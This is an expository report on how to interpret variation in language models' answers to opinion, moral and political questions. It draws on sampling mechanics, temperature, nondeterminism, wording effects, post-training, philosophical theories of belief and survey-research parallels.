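# When a language model can be said to hold a view, given that its answers vary

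## Why the same question gets different answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it answers a question by producing one word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers have put opinion polls, parliamentary motions and moral dilemmas to the models and reported where they stand, often left of centre. This method comes from polling and relies on respondents giving much the same answer if asked again a minute later, which language models often don't do.

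In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) sent the trolley problem to two OpenAI models 1,000 times each, in separate requests with identical wording. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a siding, where it will kill one. The researchers asked whether to pull the lever and told the models to answer yes or no. GPT-4o answered yes in 41.5% of the requests and no in 30.7%. It avoided the choice in 26.1%, for instance by remarking on the complexity of moral dilemmas, and declined to respond in 1.7%. o1-mini answered yes in 99.2% of the requests.

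GPT-4o's varying answers don't show that it has no view on the matter. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), two of whom also worked on the GPT-4o study, drew that kind of inference about ChatGPT in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They received arguments on both sides and concluded that ChatGPT "lacks a firm moral stance". But the article does not give the frequencies, and a model that favoured the sacrifice nineteen times in twenty would also, after enough attempts, have argued against it. How consistently a model answers also depends on the question. When Pfeffer and his colleagues asked about the footbridge dilemma, in which someone must push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o did not answer yes once in 1,000 requests.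 This time o1-mini's answers varied, with 40.1% yes, 19.4% no and 33.1% refusals.

In this report, a stance is the side that a single answer takes: for, against, neutral or none. A view is what people attribute to the model itself when they say that it believes, values or favours something. Readers can see a stance directly in an answer, but they have to infer a view from many stances, and how good that inference is depends on why the stances differ.

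### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, the probability of token i is

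p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's score and T, the temperature, is a setting that someone chooses from outside the network. The software then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

If a model must respond to "The state should abolish inheritance tax" with "agree" or "disagree", and no other token has any appreciable probability, how often it gives each answer depends only on T and the difference between the two scores. If "agree" scores 1.0 above "disagree", the software draws "agree" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the share of "agree" approaches 100%. The table gives this share for a difference of 1.0 and for two others.

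| Lead of "agree" in score | T → 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 5.0 | 100% | over 99.9% | 99% | 92% |

Testers often set the temperature to zero to get one repeatable answer. As the first column shows, a model that barely favors "agree" and a model that overwhelmingly favors it will then both agree every time. Temperature zero reveals which answer is most likely but not by how much, so it cannot show that a model is settled. A related setting, top-p, has a milder version of the same effect. It keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and discards the rest before the draw. With top-p at 0.9, a "disagree" that has a 5% chance never appears.

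A model's response distribution is the set of probabilities of its possible answers to one exact input under fixed settings. Each answer is one draw from that distribution, and variation between repeated answers to the same input is sampling noise. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers about how they work with language models and repeatedly heard that single outputs are misleading. A few draws can also mislead. If a model has a 73% chance of answering "agree", about one in five testers who ask five times will get "agree" every time.

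The share of answers that assert a proposition, here 73%, need not match a credence, which is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely someone takes the proposition to be. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow, if made to answer yes or no, may sensibly say yes every time, so that the share of yes answers is 100%.

Outside testers can no longer set the temperature on some recent models. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both temperature and top-p. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quote an error message according to which only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Testers can still study a model's views, because repeated draws at the default setting show how much its answers vary.

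### Where else the variation comes from

Random draws are one source among several. The others differ in whether the input has stayed the same.

| What differs between two runs | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The random draw of each token | Response distribution |
| The reasoning a model writes before its answer | Response distribution |
| Rounding in the server's arithmetic | Response distribution, as an outside tester sees it |
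| Temperature and top-p | Settings: the same input gets a new distribution |
| Wording of the question, order of the options | Input |
| System prompt, earlier conversation, stored memory about the user | Input, often out of the user's sight |
| Version of the model | Neither: a different model is answering |

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reasoning is itself a sequence of sampled tokens, so variation in it needs no special explanation. The randomness can then occur mostly in the reasoning rather than in the choice of final answer. Suppose that 70% of the reasoning texts a model writes on some question lead towards "agree" and 30% towards "disagree", and that the final answer follows the reasoning 99 times in 100. The model then agrees in about 70% of runs. A tester who reads the token probabilities at the final answer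 will see 99% for "agree" in some runs and 1% in others, but never a figure near 70%. For such models, only repeated, complete runs give the response distribution.

Rounding is a less obvious source of variation, because it operates even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the total. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers at Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the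 software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 texts matched. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reviews other work that finds that the number and type of processors and the numerical precision also alter what reasoning models write at temperature zero.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that differences in the last digits of the scores change which token is chosen only when the top two scores are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these differences have a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model is split on a contested question, the probabilities of its answers fall in that range. Variation at temperature zero therefore suggests that the leading answer is only slightly more probable than the next, at least when the answer is a single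 word. In longer texts, a trivial early difference, such as "Queens" instead of "New York City", can change everything after it.

Rephrasing a question can change the distribution of a model's responses. If the meaning has stayed the same, that change is a wording effect. The literature review in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reports that, on survey questions, larger models are generally more stable, but all the models remain sensitive to paraphrase and to the order of the answer options. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), by contrast, two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, stayed highly stable when the prompt changed, while smaller models occasionally changed their vote on a motion. The models' overall political placement held under every rewording, so a model can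 change its answers on single items and still lean steadily one way across many.

Changing a question's wording can also change its meaning. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs the question whether men and women should have the same rights with the question whether men should have more rights than women. A model that answers yes to the first and no to the second expresses the same stance both times. With loaded terms, it is harder to tell whether the meaning has changed. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) swapped terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" in otherwise matching questions. The swap reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for three closed ones. They concede that the paired terms may carry different presuppositions, so part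 of the shift may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question.

The same experiment shows why identical repeats are needed as a baseline. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues ran every prompt five times and counted how often the five answers fell on both sides of the neutral midpoint. This happened for between 0% and about 17% of prompts, depending on the model and format. On multiple-choice questions with loaded terms, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave answers on both sides for 4.3% of prompts, but swapping the terms reversed its side in 20.9% of pairs. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. "Measuring how much answers vary and why" gives formulas for separating sampling noise from the effect of wording.

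Much of a model's input is not in the question. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. The input also includes the earlier turns of the conversation and any notes the service has stored about the user. As a stand-in for such notes, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed short biographies of invented users before unchanged survey questions. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B, both in the direction of the user's politics. Two people who type the same sentence into the same app may therefore get answers drawn from different distributions. The section "Deciding whose view it is" covers what counts as "the model", as opposed to one conversation or one character it has adopted.

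Finally, providers can update a model or the software around it without notice. The contrast between GPT-4o and o1-mini on the lever shows how much two models released four months apart under the ChatGPT name can differ. For this reason, Pfeffer and colleagues call any assessment of such systems a snapshot. If answers differ between March and June, each version may still be stable.

### What training does to the spread

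Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text by many authors, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model, using example dialogues and ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Post-training tends to narrow the response distribution.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models and read the probability of each answer option directly from the next-token scores. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model post-trained on human feedback, typically gave a single option a probability above 0.99, while base models spread their probability more widely. Text-davinci-003's answers were close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement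 within those groups. For example, it expressed more than 99% approval for Joe Biden. Santurkar and her colleagues regarded the models as reflecting the opinions of the people involved in making them, and did not take the results as evidence that the models had opinions.

Recent models show the same narrowing on questions that don't involve opinion. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The base version of Qwen3-8B came fairly close, picking each digit between 5% and 14% of the time. The post-trained version picked one digit 66% of the time and another 31%. Raising the temperature did not remove the bias, and when models chose from a list of words, reordering the list changed which words they chose most often. Nobody would say Qwen has a conviction about digits, so a 99% share for one answer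 to a political question is weak evidence of conviction until someone has checked how lopsided the same model's answers are on questions that don't involve opinion. Post-training also doesn't always narrow the spread, as GPT-4o's scattered answers about the lever show.

Post-training also teaches models to stay neutral or decline, and how often they do so varies by topic. In the biography experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 72% of the prompts about abortion and 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating on only 48% of the plain survey questions, mostly because it wrote overviews of the issue instead. Such answers belong in the response distribution. If a tester drops them, GPT-4o's rate of yes answers on the lever question rises from 41.5% to 57%, and the model seems to have a moderate leaning even though it took no side in more than a quarter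 of its answers.

### Reliability, validity and the kind of question

Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, the degree to which it measures what its users claim it measures. Asking a model one question at temperature zero, on a server with the rounding problem fixed, is perfectly reliable because the model gives the same answer every time. It is also a valid way to find the top-scoring option for that exact wording. But it may be worthless as a measurement of the model's view, because another wording could reverse the answer just as reliably.

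*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares several ways of prompting models for their political stance and concludes that disagreement between the methods does not necessarily mean a model's view is unstable. A model may avoid taking a stance or address a side issue under one method but answer the question under another.

The meaning of mixed answers also depends on the kind of question. A factual question, such as whether violent crime rose last year, has a correct answer that testers can check the model against. Mixed answers there suggest ignorance or uncertainty, and it makes sense to ask about the model's credence. A moral question has no answer that everyone accepts as correct. An even split on whether to pull the lever might reflect two considerations of similar weight, or only the mixture of opinions in the training text. Policy questions combine both kinds. Whether to raise the minimum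 wage depends on the factual question of how the rise would affect employment and the moral question of how much a lost job should count against higher pay for those who keep theirs. A model could answer both questions consistently and still split on the policy, depending on which consideration its sampled reasoning raised first. To explain such a split, testers have to ask the factual and moral questions separately.

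## What it takes to hold a view

Suppose a model agrees in 70% of its answers that the state should abolish inheritance tax and disagrees in the other 30%. Collecting more answers would make the figure more exact, but it wouldn't settle whether the model holds a view, because that also depends on what holding a view involves. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly about human belief, the attitude of taking something to be true. They disagree about how much a believer's behaviour can vary, and about whether to judge belief by behaviour at all.

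### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies this definition to language models. The position goes back to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a stranger's language from scratch. If the stranger says a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter can take the sentence to mean "it is raining" only by assuming that the stranger notices the rain and believes it is raining. The interpreter has to work out meanings and beliefs together, and can do so only if the stranger is largely rational. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about a speaker's beliefs.

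According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour people can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *AI Wellbeing*). He also required that attributing beliefs to the system explain more than describing it as a physical object or an artefact would. This requirement is meant to exclude things like thermometers, even though one can predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it believes the room is warm.

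Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some programs built on language models meet the requirements for holding a view. Their example is a simulated town whose inhabitants each combine a language model with a stored record of observations and plans. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. It is hard to explain what the conversations had in common or why a party took shape without mentioning that goal.

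An interpretationist would ask what "the model favours abolishing inheritance tax" helps to predict beyond the 70% itself. A model that favours abolition should also tend to find fault with arguments for the tax, and to propose abolition when a user asks for budget ideas. If it does neither, the attribution only restates the 70%. Bryan Wilder, a machine-learning researcher, adds in the blog post *do llms have beliefs* that good predictions are not enough, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. Anyone attributing a belief therefore also needs a standard for what a rational agent would believe, given its information. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that highly capable models are coherent enough for such attributions to predict their behaviour well. The section "Testing whether one belief or value explains many answers" describes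 the method.

Some people regard beliefs of this kind as a convenient fiction. *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, treats them as real. Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which geologists accept because the best theory of the evidence includes them. He and Lederman assign beliefs to individual conversations rather than to the model as a whole. On that view, a 70% rate across conversations could reflect a belief in favour of abolition in most conversations and a belief against it in the rest. David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to leave open whether such states are real beliefs. The section "Deciding whose view it is" discusses his proposal.

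### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) compares beliefs to character traits. Being hot-tempered means tending to flare up at small provocations, cool off slowly and so on. Believing that there is beer in the fridge likewise means tending to say so, look there when one wants a beer, feel surprised to find none and conclude that the fridge is not empty. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The more of these dispositions a person has, and the more central they are to the belief, the more accurate it is to say that the person holds it.

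Dispositions don't always show, as when Joe knows that he has beer but denies it to a thirsty guest because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel excuses such a lapse if it is confined to a narrow range of circumstances and Joe acts like a believer again once the guest has left. The same reasoning applies to models that decline to answer, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did on most prompts about abortion. If a model refuses the direct question but leans one way when it summarises court rulings or edits speeches on the subject, its refusal resembles Joe's denial. If its other work shows no leaning, the model may have no view.

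Schwitzgebel developed the account largely for cases in which people's dispositions conflict. In one example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, yet she is afraid when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel thinks no further fact would settle whether she believes that he smokes. In his view, she is in between believing and not believing, and the most accurate description of her lists the situations in which she is disposed to act, feel or speak as if he smokes and those in which she isn't. He also denies that she has an intermediate credence, such as 0.6, because she feels quite confident on each occasion, sometimes that he smokes and sometimes that he doesn't. Critics doubt that he has ruled out an explanation by degrees of belief, since Geraldine's confidence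 might simply rise and fall with her circumstances.

A model that changes sides when "illegal immigrants" replaces "undocumented migrants" can resemble Geraldine more than an undecided voter, since each of its answers may be emphatic. A list of the wordings that produce each stance would then describe the model better than an average of its answers. But Schwitzgebel concedes that if most people were like Geraldine, there would be little point in talking about beliefs. Such talk is useful because people who show some of the dispositions that go with a belief usually show the others. Researchers have to establish whether this is also true of language models, separately for each model and topic.

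Schwitzgebel's account also includes conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise, so a system without consciousness could be a borderline believer at most. For practical purposes, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* suggests the term "belief*", which drops the requirement of consciousness. A model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently gives that answer to a direct question and frequently relies on it when writing about something else. A model that agrees seven times in ten on inheritance tax does not answer consistently, so it has at best part of the pattern required for a belief* on that topic.

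### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists, who according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are probably the majority of philosophers of mind, hold that a belief is a state inside the believer. The state has to represent something and also function as a belief, for instance by combining with other beliefs in reasoning and with desires to produce action. On this view, two systems could behave identically even though only one has beliefs. A program that looked up every answer in an enormous prepared table might be perfectly consistent and still have no states that function as beliefs.

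Schwitzgebel finds it more natural to ignore internal organisation when attributing beliefs. He imagines an alien, organised internally in a completely different way from us, that recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, thinks less of anyone who wears them and would buy a pair only as a joke. He suggests that most people would say it believes plaid dungarees are hideous. But the alien also has the matching feelings, so the example doesn't show that behaviour alone is enough for belief.

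Containing information is not enough for representationalists either. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that people can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. They add that a belief must have the function of being true, which is why a false belief is defective but imagining something false is not. A base model's internal states have the function of predicting text, and a state that represents a popular myth may do that perfectly. They conclude that base models generally have no beliefs, even if their internal states represent the world. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the further function of being true, and so turn them into beliefs.

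On this account, a 70% rate of agreement could have several explanations. A model might have one stable internal state that sampling or awkward wording sometimes keeps out of its answers. It might also store two contradictory claims and draw on one or the other depending on the prompt, which representationalists can accept more easily than dispositionalists. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell these apart. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* proposes that researchers specify what beliefs, desires and intentions each do, then look for an internal state that fits exactly one of the specifications. The paper also argues that this work has to start from behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein likewise look for both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. The section "Looking for the view inside the network"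 covers the conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024).

### A character without a holder

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that it makes no sense to attribute beliefs to a bare language model. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, his reason is that once training is over, the model has no access to an external reality to check its words against. We can still speak of the knowledge in a model, as we do of the knowledge in an encyclopedia. Shanahan takes the question of belief more seriously for chatbots, because they have some contact with the world through their users.

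*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes a chatbot's output as the performance of a character and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and keeps it in mind. A chatbot may answer every question and then name a pencil, but if the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. The paper also suggests using repeated sampling to distinguish between kinds of false statement. If the chatbot is making something up, its answers to the same prompt will vary widely in content, whereas a falsehood it absorbed in training will come back nearly every time.

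On the role-play account, a model's opinions vary because it can play many characters with different opinions. Frankish (2024) argues in *What are large language models doing* that people answer questions for reasons, such as wanting to inform someone, and that a model's "agree" is not an assertion if nothing in the model corresponds to such reasons. Role play explains less when the character hardly changes. If a model plays a character with the same political opinions in nearly every conversation, and acts on those opinions when it uses tools, an interpretationist can use them to predict its behaviour just as they would predict a person's.

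Lederman and Mahowald discuss the idea that models are cultural technologies, like libraries or printing presses, which transmit what people have written. They argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from human text. But models also coin new names for new things, and those names don't get their reference from human text. One solution is to say that the model intends to refer to something. Interpretationists can accept this without crediting the model with consciousness or intelligence.

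*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines two ways of arguing that models have no minds. One is to show that an apparently thoughtful behaviour breaks down when the situation changes. The other is to show that causes such as the training text explain the behaviour, so there is no need to assume beliefs. It concludes that neither argument is decisive. It accepts attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models under certain conditions, but urges more caution about consciousness.

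### What pollsters found in people

Survey researchers were troubled by unstable answers long before anyone polled a language model. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The overall percentages barely changed, but many individuals switched sides. Answers about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business closely matched a simple model in which a minority never changed their minds and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and gave an answer only because the interviewer wanted one. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce much the same switching among people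 whose attitudes were stable.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, gave up the assumption that people have either one settled attitude on an issue or none. In their theory, most people have many considerations, some for and some against, and answer by averaging those that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the person has just been thinking about, including the question itself. In an earlier paper, *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that changing the way a question framed an issue shifted support in only two of the four policy areas he examined. Zaller later acknowledged that his model of public opinion overlooks some attitudes that political leaders find harder to shape.

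This theory fits especially well with models that write out their reasoning, because the considerations appear in the text. Suppose each consideration a model raises about inheritance tax has a 70% chance of favouring abolition, independently of the others, and the model sides with the majority. With one consideration per answer, it favours abolition 70% of the time. With three, this rises to 78%, and with nine, to 90%. The balance of considerations is the same in all three cases, so a developer could make a model look more convinced just by letting it reason for longer.

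Non-attitudes are the better comparison when no considerations are at work, as when the post-trained Qwen3-8B kept picking the same digit. Converse's respondents without opinions split about half and half, but the Qwen example shows that a model can heavily favour one option for no reason. Testers therefore can't recognise a model's non-attitudes by an even split. Unlike pollsters, whose respondents will remember a question the second time, testers can put the identical question to a thousand fresh copies of a model.

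### Four readings of a 70% rate

The 70% might reflect a credence of 0.7, a firm view that the model reports unreliably, a mixture of personas with different views, or no view. Repeating the question can't distinguish between these possibilities, because all four are compatible with the same distribution of answers. Other tests should give different results depending on which one is true.

| Reading | What a tester should also find |
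|---|---|
| Credence of 0.7 | Asked for a probability or offered bets, the model responds as if the probability were about 0.7, and relevant evidence moves it |
| Firm view, reported noisily | On each of many related questions, the model usually gives the answer that fits the view, and its errors are scattered |
| Several personas mixed | In about 70% of conversations nearly all related answers fit one view, and in the rest nearly all fit the opposite view |
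| No view | The rate depends on irrelevant details such as the order of the options and predicts little about related answers |

Noise and personas can produce very different results. Suppose a tester asks ten related questions in each conversation, all worded so that "agree" fits support for abolition. If the model firmly supports abolition and each answer independently has a 70% chance of expressing that view, it will agree with at most one of the ten in only about one conversation in 7,000. If it instead adopts an opposing persona in 30% of conversations, that result will occur in nearly 30% of them.

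Real tests are harder to interpret, because a model can read its earlier answers in the same conversation and may stick to the first one, so that one accidental "disagree" leads to nine more. The tester can check for this by writing a first answer into the conversation and seeing whether the rest follow it. If they do, clustered answers don't necessarily show that the model had a view when the conversation began. More than one of the readings can also apply to the same model, for instance if one persona has a firm view and another has none.

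Credence is the hardest reading to apply to inheritance tax, because people disagree about whether "the state should abolish inheritance tax" can be true in the way a forecast of the tax's revenue can. Someone who thinks it can be true may speak of a credence in it. A tester who doesn't think so can ask for credences in the relevant factual claims and treat the rest as a matter of values.

### Attributing credences to models

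Researchers estimate models' credences, or degrees of belief, by asking models how confident they are, by counting answers over repeated samples or by reading token probabilities. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that researchers mean these attributions literally, and that models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn that the usual methods may not measure credences even if models have them, in which case most published figures would be false.

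Hofweber and colleagues offer an explicit definition. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). They do the same for ways of dissenting, which gives ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Dividing by the sum removes evasions and refusals, which lower the probability of "yes" without indicating disbelief. This is reasonable for a factual question that a model dodges for unrelated reasons. But on a contested moral question, the evasion may be the most informative part of the response. The formula gives 0.57 for GPT-4o's answers about the trolley lever, and it would give the same number for a model that declined 98% of the time and otherwise split 57 to 43 between "yes" and "no".

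The definition also relies on token probabilities, which post-training changes, so it would treat many of text-davinci-003's lopsided poll answers as near-certainties. For a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of an immediate "yes" may have little to do with its eventual answer. Hofweber and colleagues restrict the definition to "revealed belief" because it fails for a model that lies. Keeling and Street's warning applies because the formula always produces a number, whether or not that number measures confidence.

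### What a value adds to a belief

A person can be certain that honesty is good and still care very little about it. Valuing honesty means giving it weight against other things, such as kindness, profit or winning an argument, and that weight is separate from how confident the person is that honesty is good. Someone who is only 70% sure that insects can suffer may still give their suffering great weight in case they can. How often a model agrees that "honesty is important" doesn't directly measure its confidence or the weight it gives honesty.

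Values also have to show in conduct. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, rejects the theory that sincerely endorsing the claim that the working poor deserve as much respect as the highly paid is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it. He argues that to believe it fully, one must also "walk the walk". His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* treats people who sincerely call all races intellectually equal, but act as if they were not, as in-between cases of belief. *A dispositional approach to attitudes* extends the account to valuing, for example valuing kindness over intelligence.

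By this standard, a model that values honesty would do more than rate honesty highly in a questionnaire. It would object when a user asks for a fake product review, and it would report a failed test even if hiding the failure would make its work look better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that some philosophers also associate desire with a tendency to notice things relevant to what one wants. A model that valued honesty might point out a misleading chart in a report it had only been asked to proofread. Such behaviour is not conclusive, because a system prompt or a narrow training rule could produce it. It is stronger evidence if it persists across many kinds of task, when nobody has mentioned honesty, and when the model has to give up something else it pursues.

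### Whether inconsistency rules out belief

Krügel and his colleagues got arguments from ChatGPT on both sides of the trolley problem and concluded that it had no firm moral stance. Sceptics can generalise this to argue that models have no beliefs, because they both assert and deny the same thing, which a believer doesn't do. Davidson's theory gives this some support, since it holds that an interpreter who can find no rational pattern in someone's behaviour has no grounds for attributing any particular belief to them.

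Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because the norms of rationality apply to people, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it. A language model that gives contradictory answers may therefore have inconsistent beliefs or no beliefs at all.

Whether the norms of coherence apply to a model depends, in their view, on its training. A base model learns from text by authors who contradict one another, so it does its task well when it reproduces their contradictions. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so beliefs that aim to match it should contain none either. Post-training a model to be truthful gives it the same aim, so the norms apply to it too.

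This extends to credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that violent crime rose last year and, when asked separately, a credence of 0.6 that it did not. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squared differences between the credences and these values. If crime rose, the model scores 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. If it didn't, the model scores 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, would have scored 0.32 or 0.72, which is more accurate in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every set of credences that breaks the rules of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate whatever the facts are.

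The weak point in Hofweber and colleagues' argument is the claim that training gives a model's answers the aim of being true. They admit that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which may not be close enough to rewarding what is true. They also see no easy way to tell whether a contradiction in a current model's answers is a failure of coherence or faithful learning from contradictory text. To separate the two, they propose training models from scratch on data whose coherence the experimenters control. Their case is weaker still on moral and political questions. Where developers reward neutrality or politeness rather than a correct answer, it is hard to see how training could give a model's opinions that aim.

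A common reply to the sceptics is that people are inconsistent too. Converse's respondents changed sides between interviews, and few people would conclude that they had no beliefs about anything. Some philosophers have similarly argued against Davidson that people with delusions are seriously irrational but still have beliefs. The reply refutes the claim that any inconsistency rules out belief, but it doesn't show that a given model has a particular belief. People are inconsistent in some ways, but the rest of their behaviour is steady enough to make their other beliefs easy to attribute. A sceptic can accept that someone who holds a belief may occasionally lapse, and still object that a 70–30 split on repeated, identical questions is more than an occasional lapse.

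Whether varying answers are inconsistent also depends on what holds the view. If each conversation is a separate believer, as Goldstein and Lederman propose, two conversations that disagree are no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. But anyone who defends the model's consistency this way can no longer claim that the model as a whole supports or opposes inheritance tax.

Sceptics have a better rejoinder, which is that people remember what they have committed to and others can hold them to it. A politician who supported a tax on Monday and opposes it on Tuesday has to explain the change, withdraw one of the statements or lose credibility. Schwitzgebel describes a milder everyday form of this, in which people want to know whether Geraldine "really" believes that her son smokes, and put social pressure on one another to fit a recognisable pattern. A chatbot that starts each conversation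 afresh has no record of Monday's answer and does not have to explain a different one on Tuesday.

Whether a speaker can be held to an earlier statement is important, but it concerns accountability more than belief. A person with severe amnesia who looks out of the window can believe that it is raining, although nobody can hold them to it an hour later. A model also has a record of what it said within a conversation, and services that store notes about users can carry some of that record into later conversations. Testers can look for something like a commitment by showing a model its earlier answer and seeing whether it defends the answer or gives a reason for changing it. They should also show it an answer that it never gave, since a model that defends both equally well is only continuing the text in front of it.

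## Choosing how to ask

To find out where a model stands on inheritance tax, a tester can ask it to pick an option, rate a statement or write an essay, for example. A model that agrees in one format may disagree or decline to answer in another, partly because each format rules out some answers and adds pressures of its own.

| Format | What it captures | What it imposes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
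| Forced choice | Which option comes out ahead | A side, even for a model that would otherwise take none | Hides indifference and refusal |
| Rating scale | Direction and stated strength, in comparable numbers | A fixed set of grades | A model may favour certain grades whatever the statement |
| Token probabilities | How probability divides between the options, without repeated sampling | An answer that begins at a known position | The most likely first token may not match the written answer |
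| Open answer | Arguments, qualifications and refusals | Little beyond the question | Someone has to judge which stance the text takes |
| Essay or reply | Stances in work that resembles ordinary use | A task and an audience | The request may supply the stance |
| Long conversation | Whether a stance survives pressure | A user who insists or argues | The model may adopt the user's side or play a character |

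### The Political Compass Test

Early studies of models' politics often used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then places them on a scale from left to right on economics and another from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed twelve papers that had given the test to language models and found that ten used prompts intended to make the models choose one of the four answers.

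They then gave the test to ten models at temperature zero, without telling the models that they had to choose. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth picked one only once. Even the model that picked an option most often, a version of Mistral 7B, didn't pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the answers that did not fit the format, all of which a forced choice would have ruled out. Of these, 95 included a prominent disclaimer that the model could not express an opinion, yet 63 of the 100 gave arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Only six were refusals to answer.

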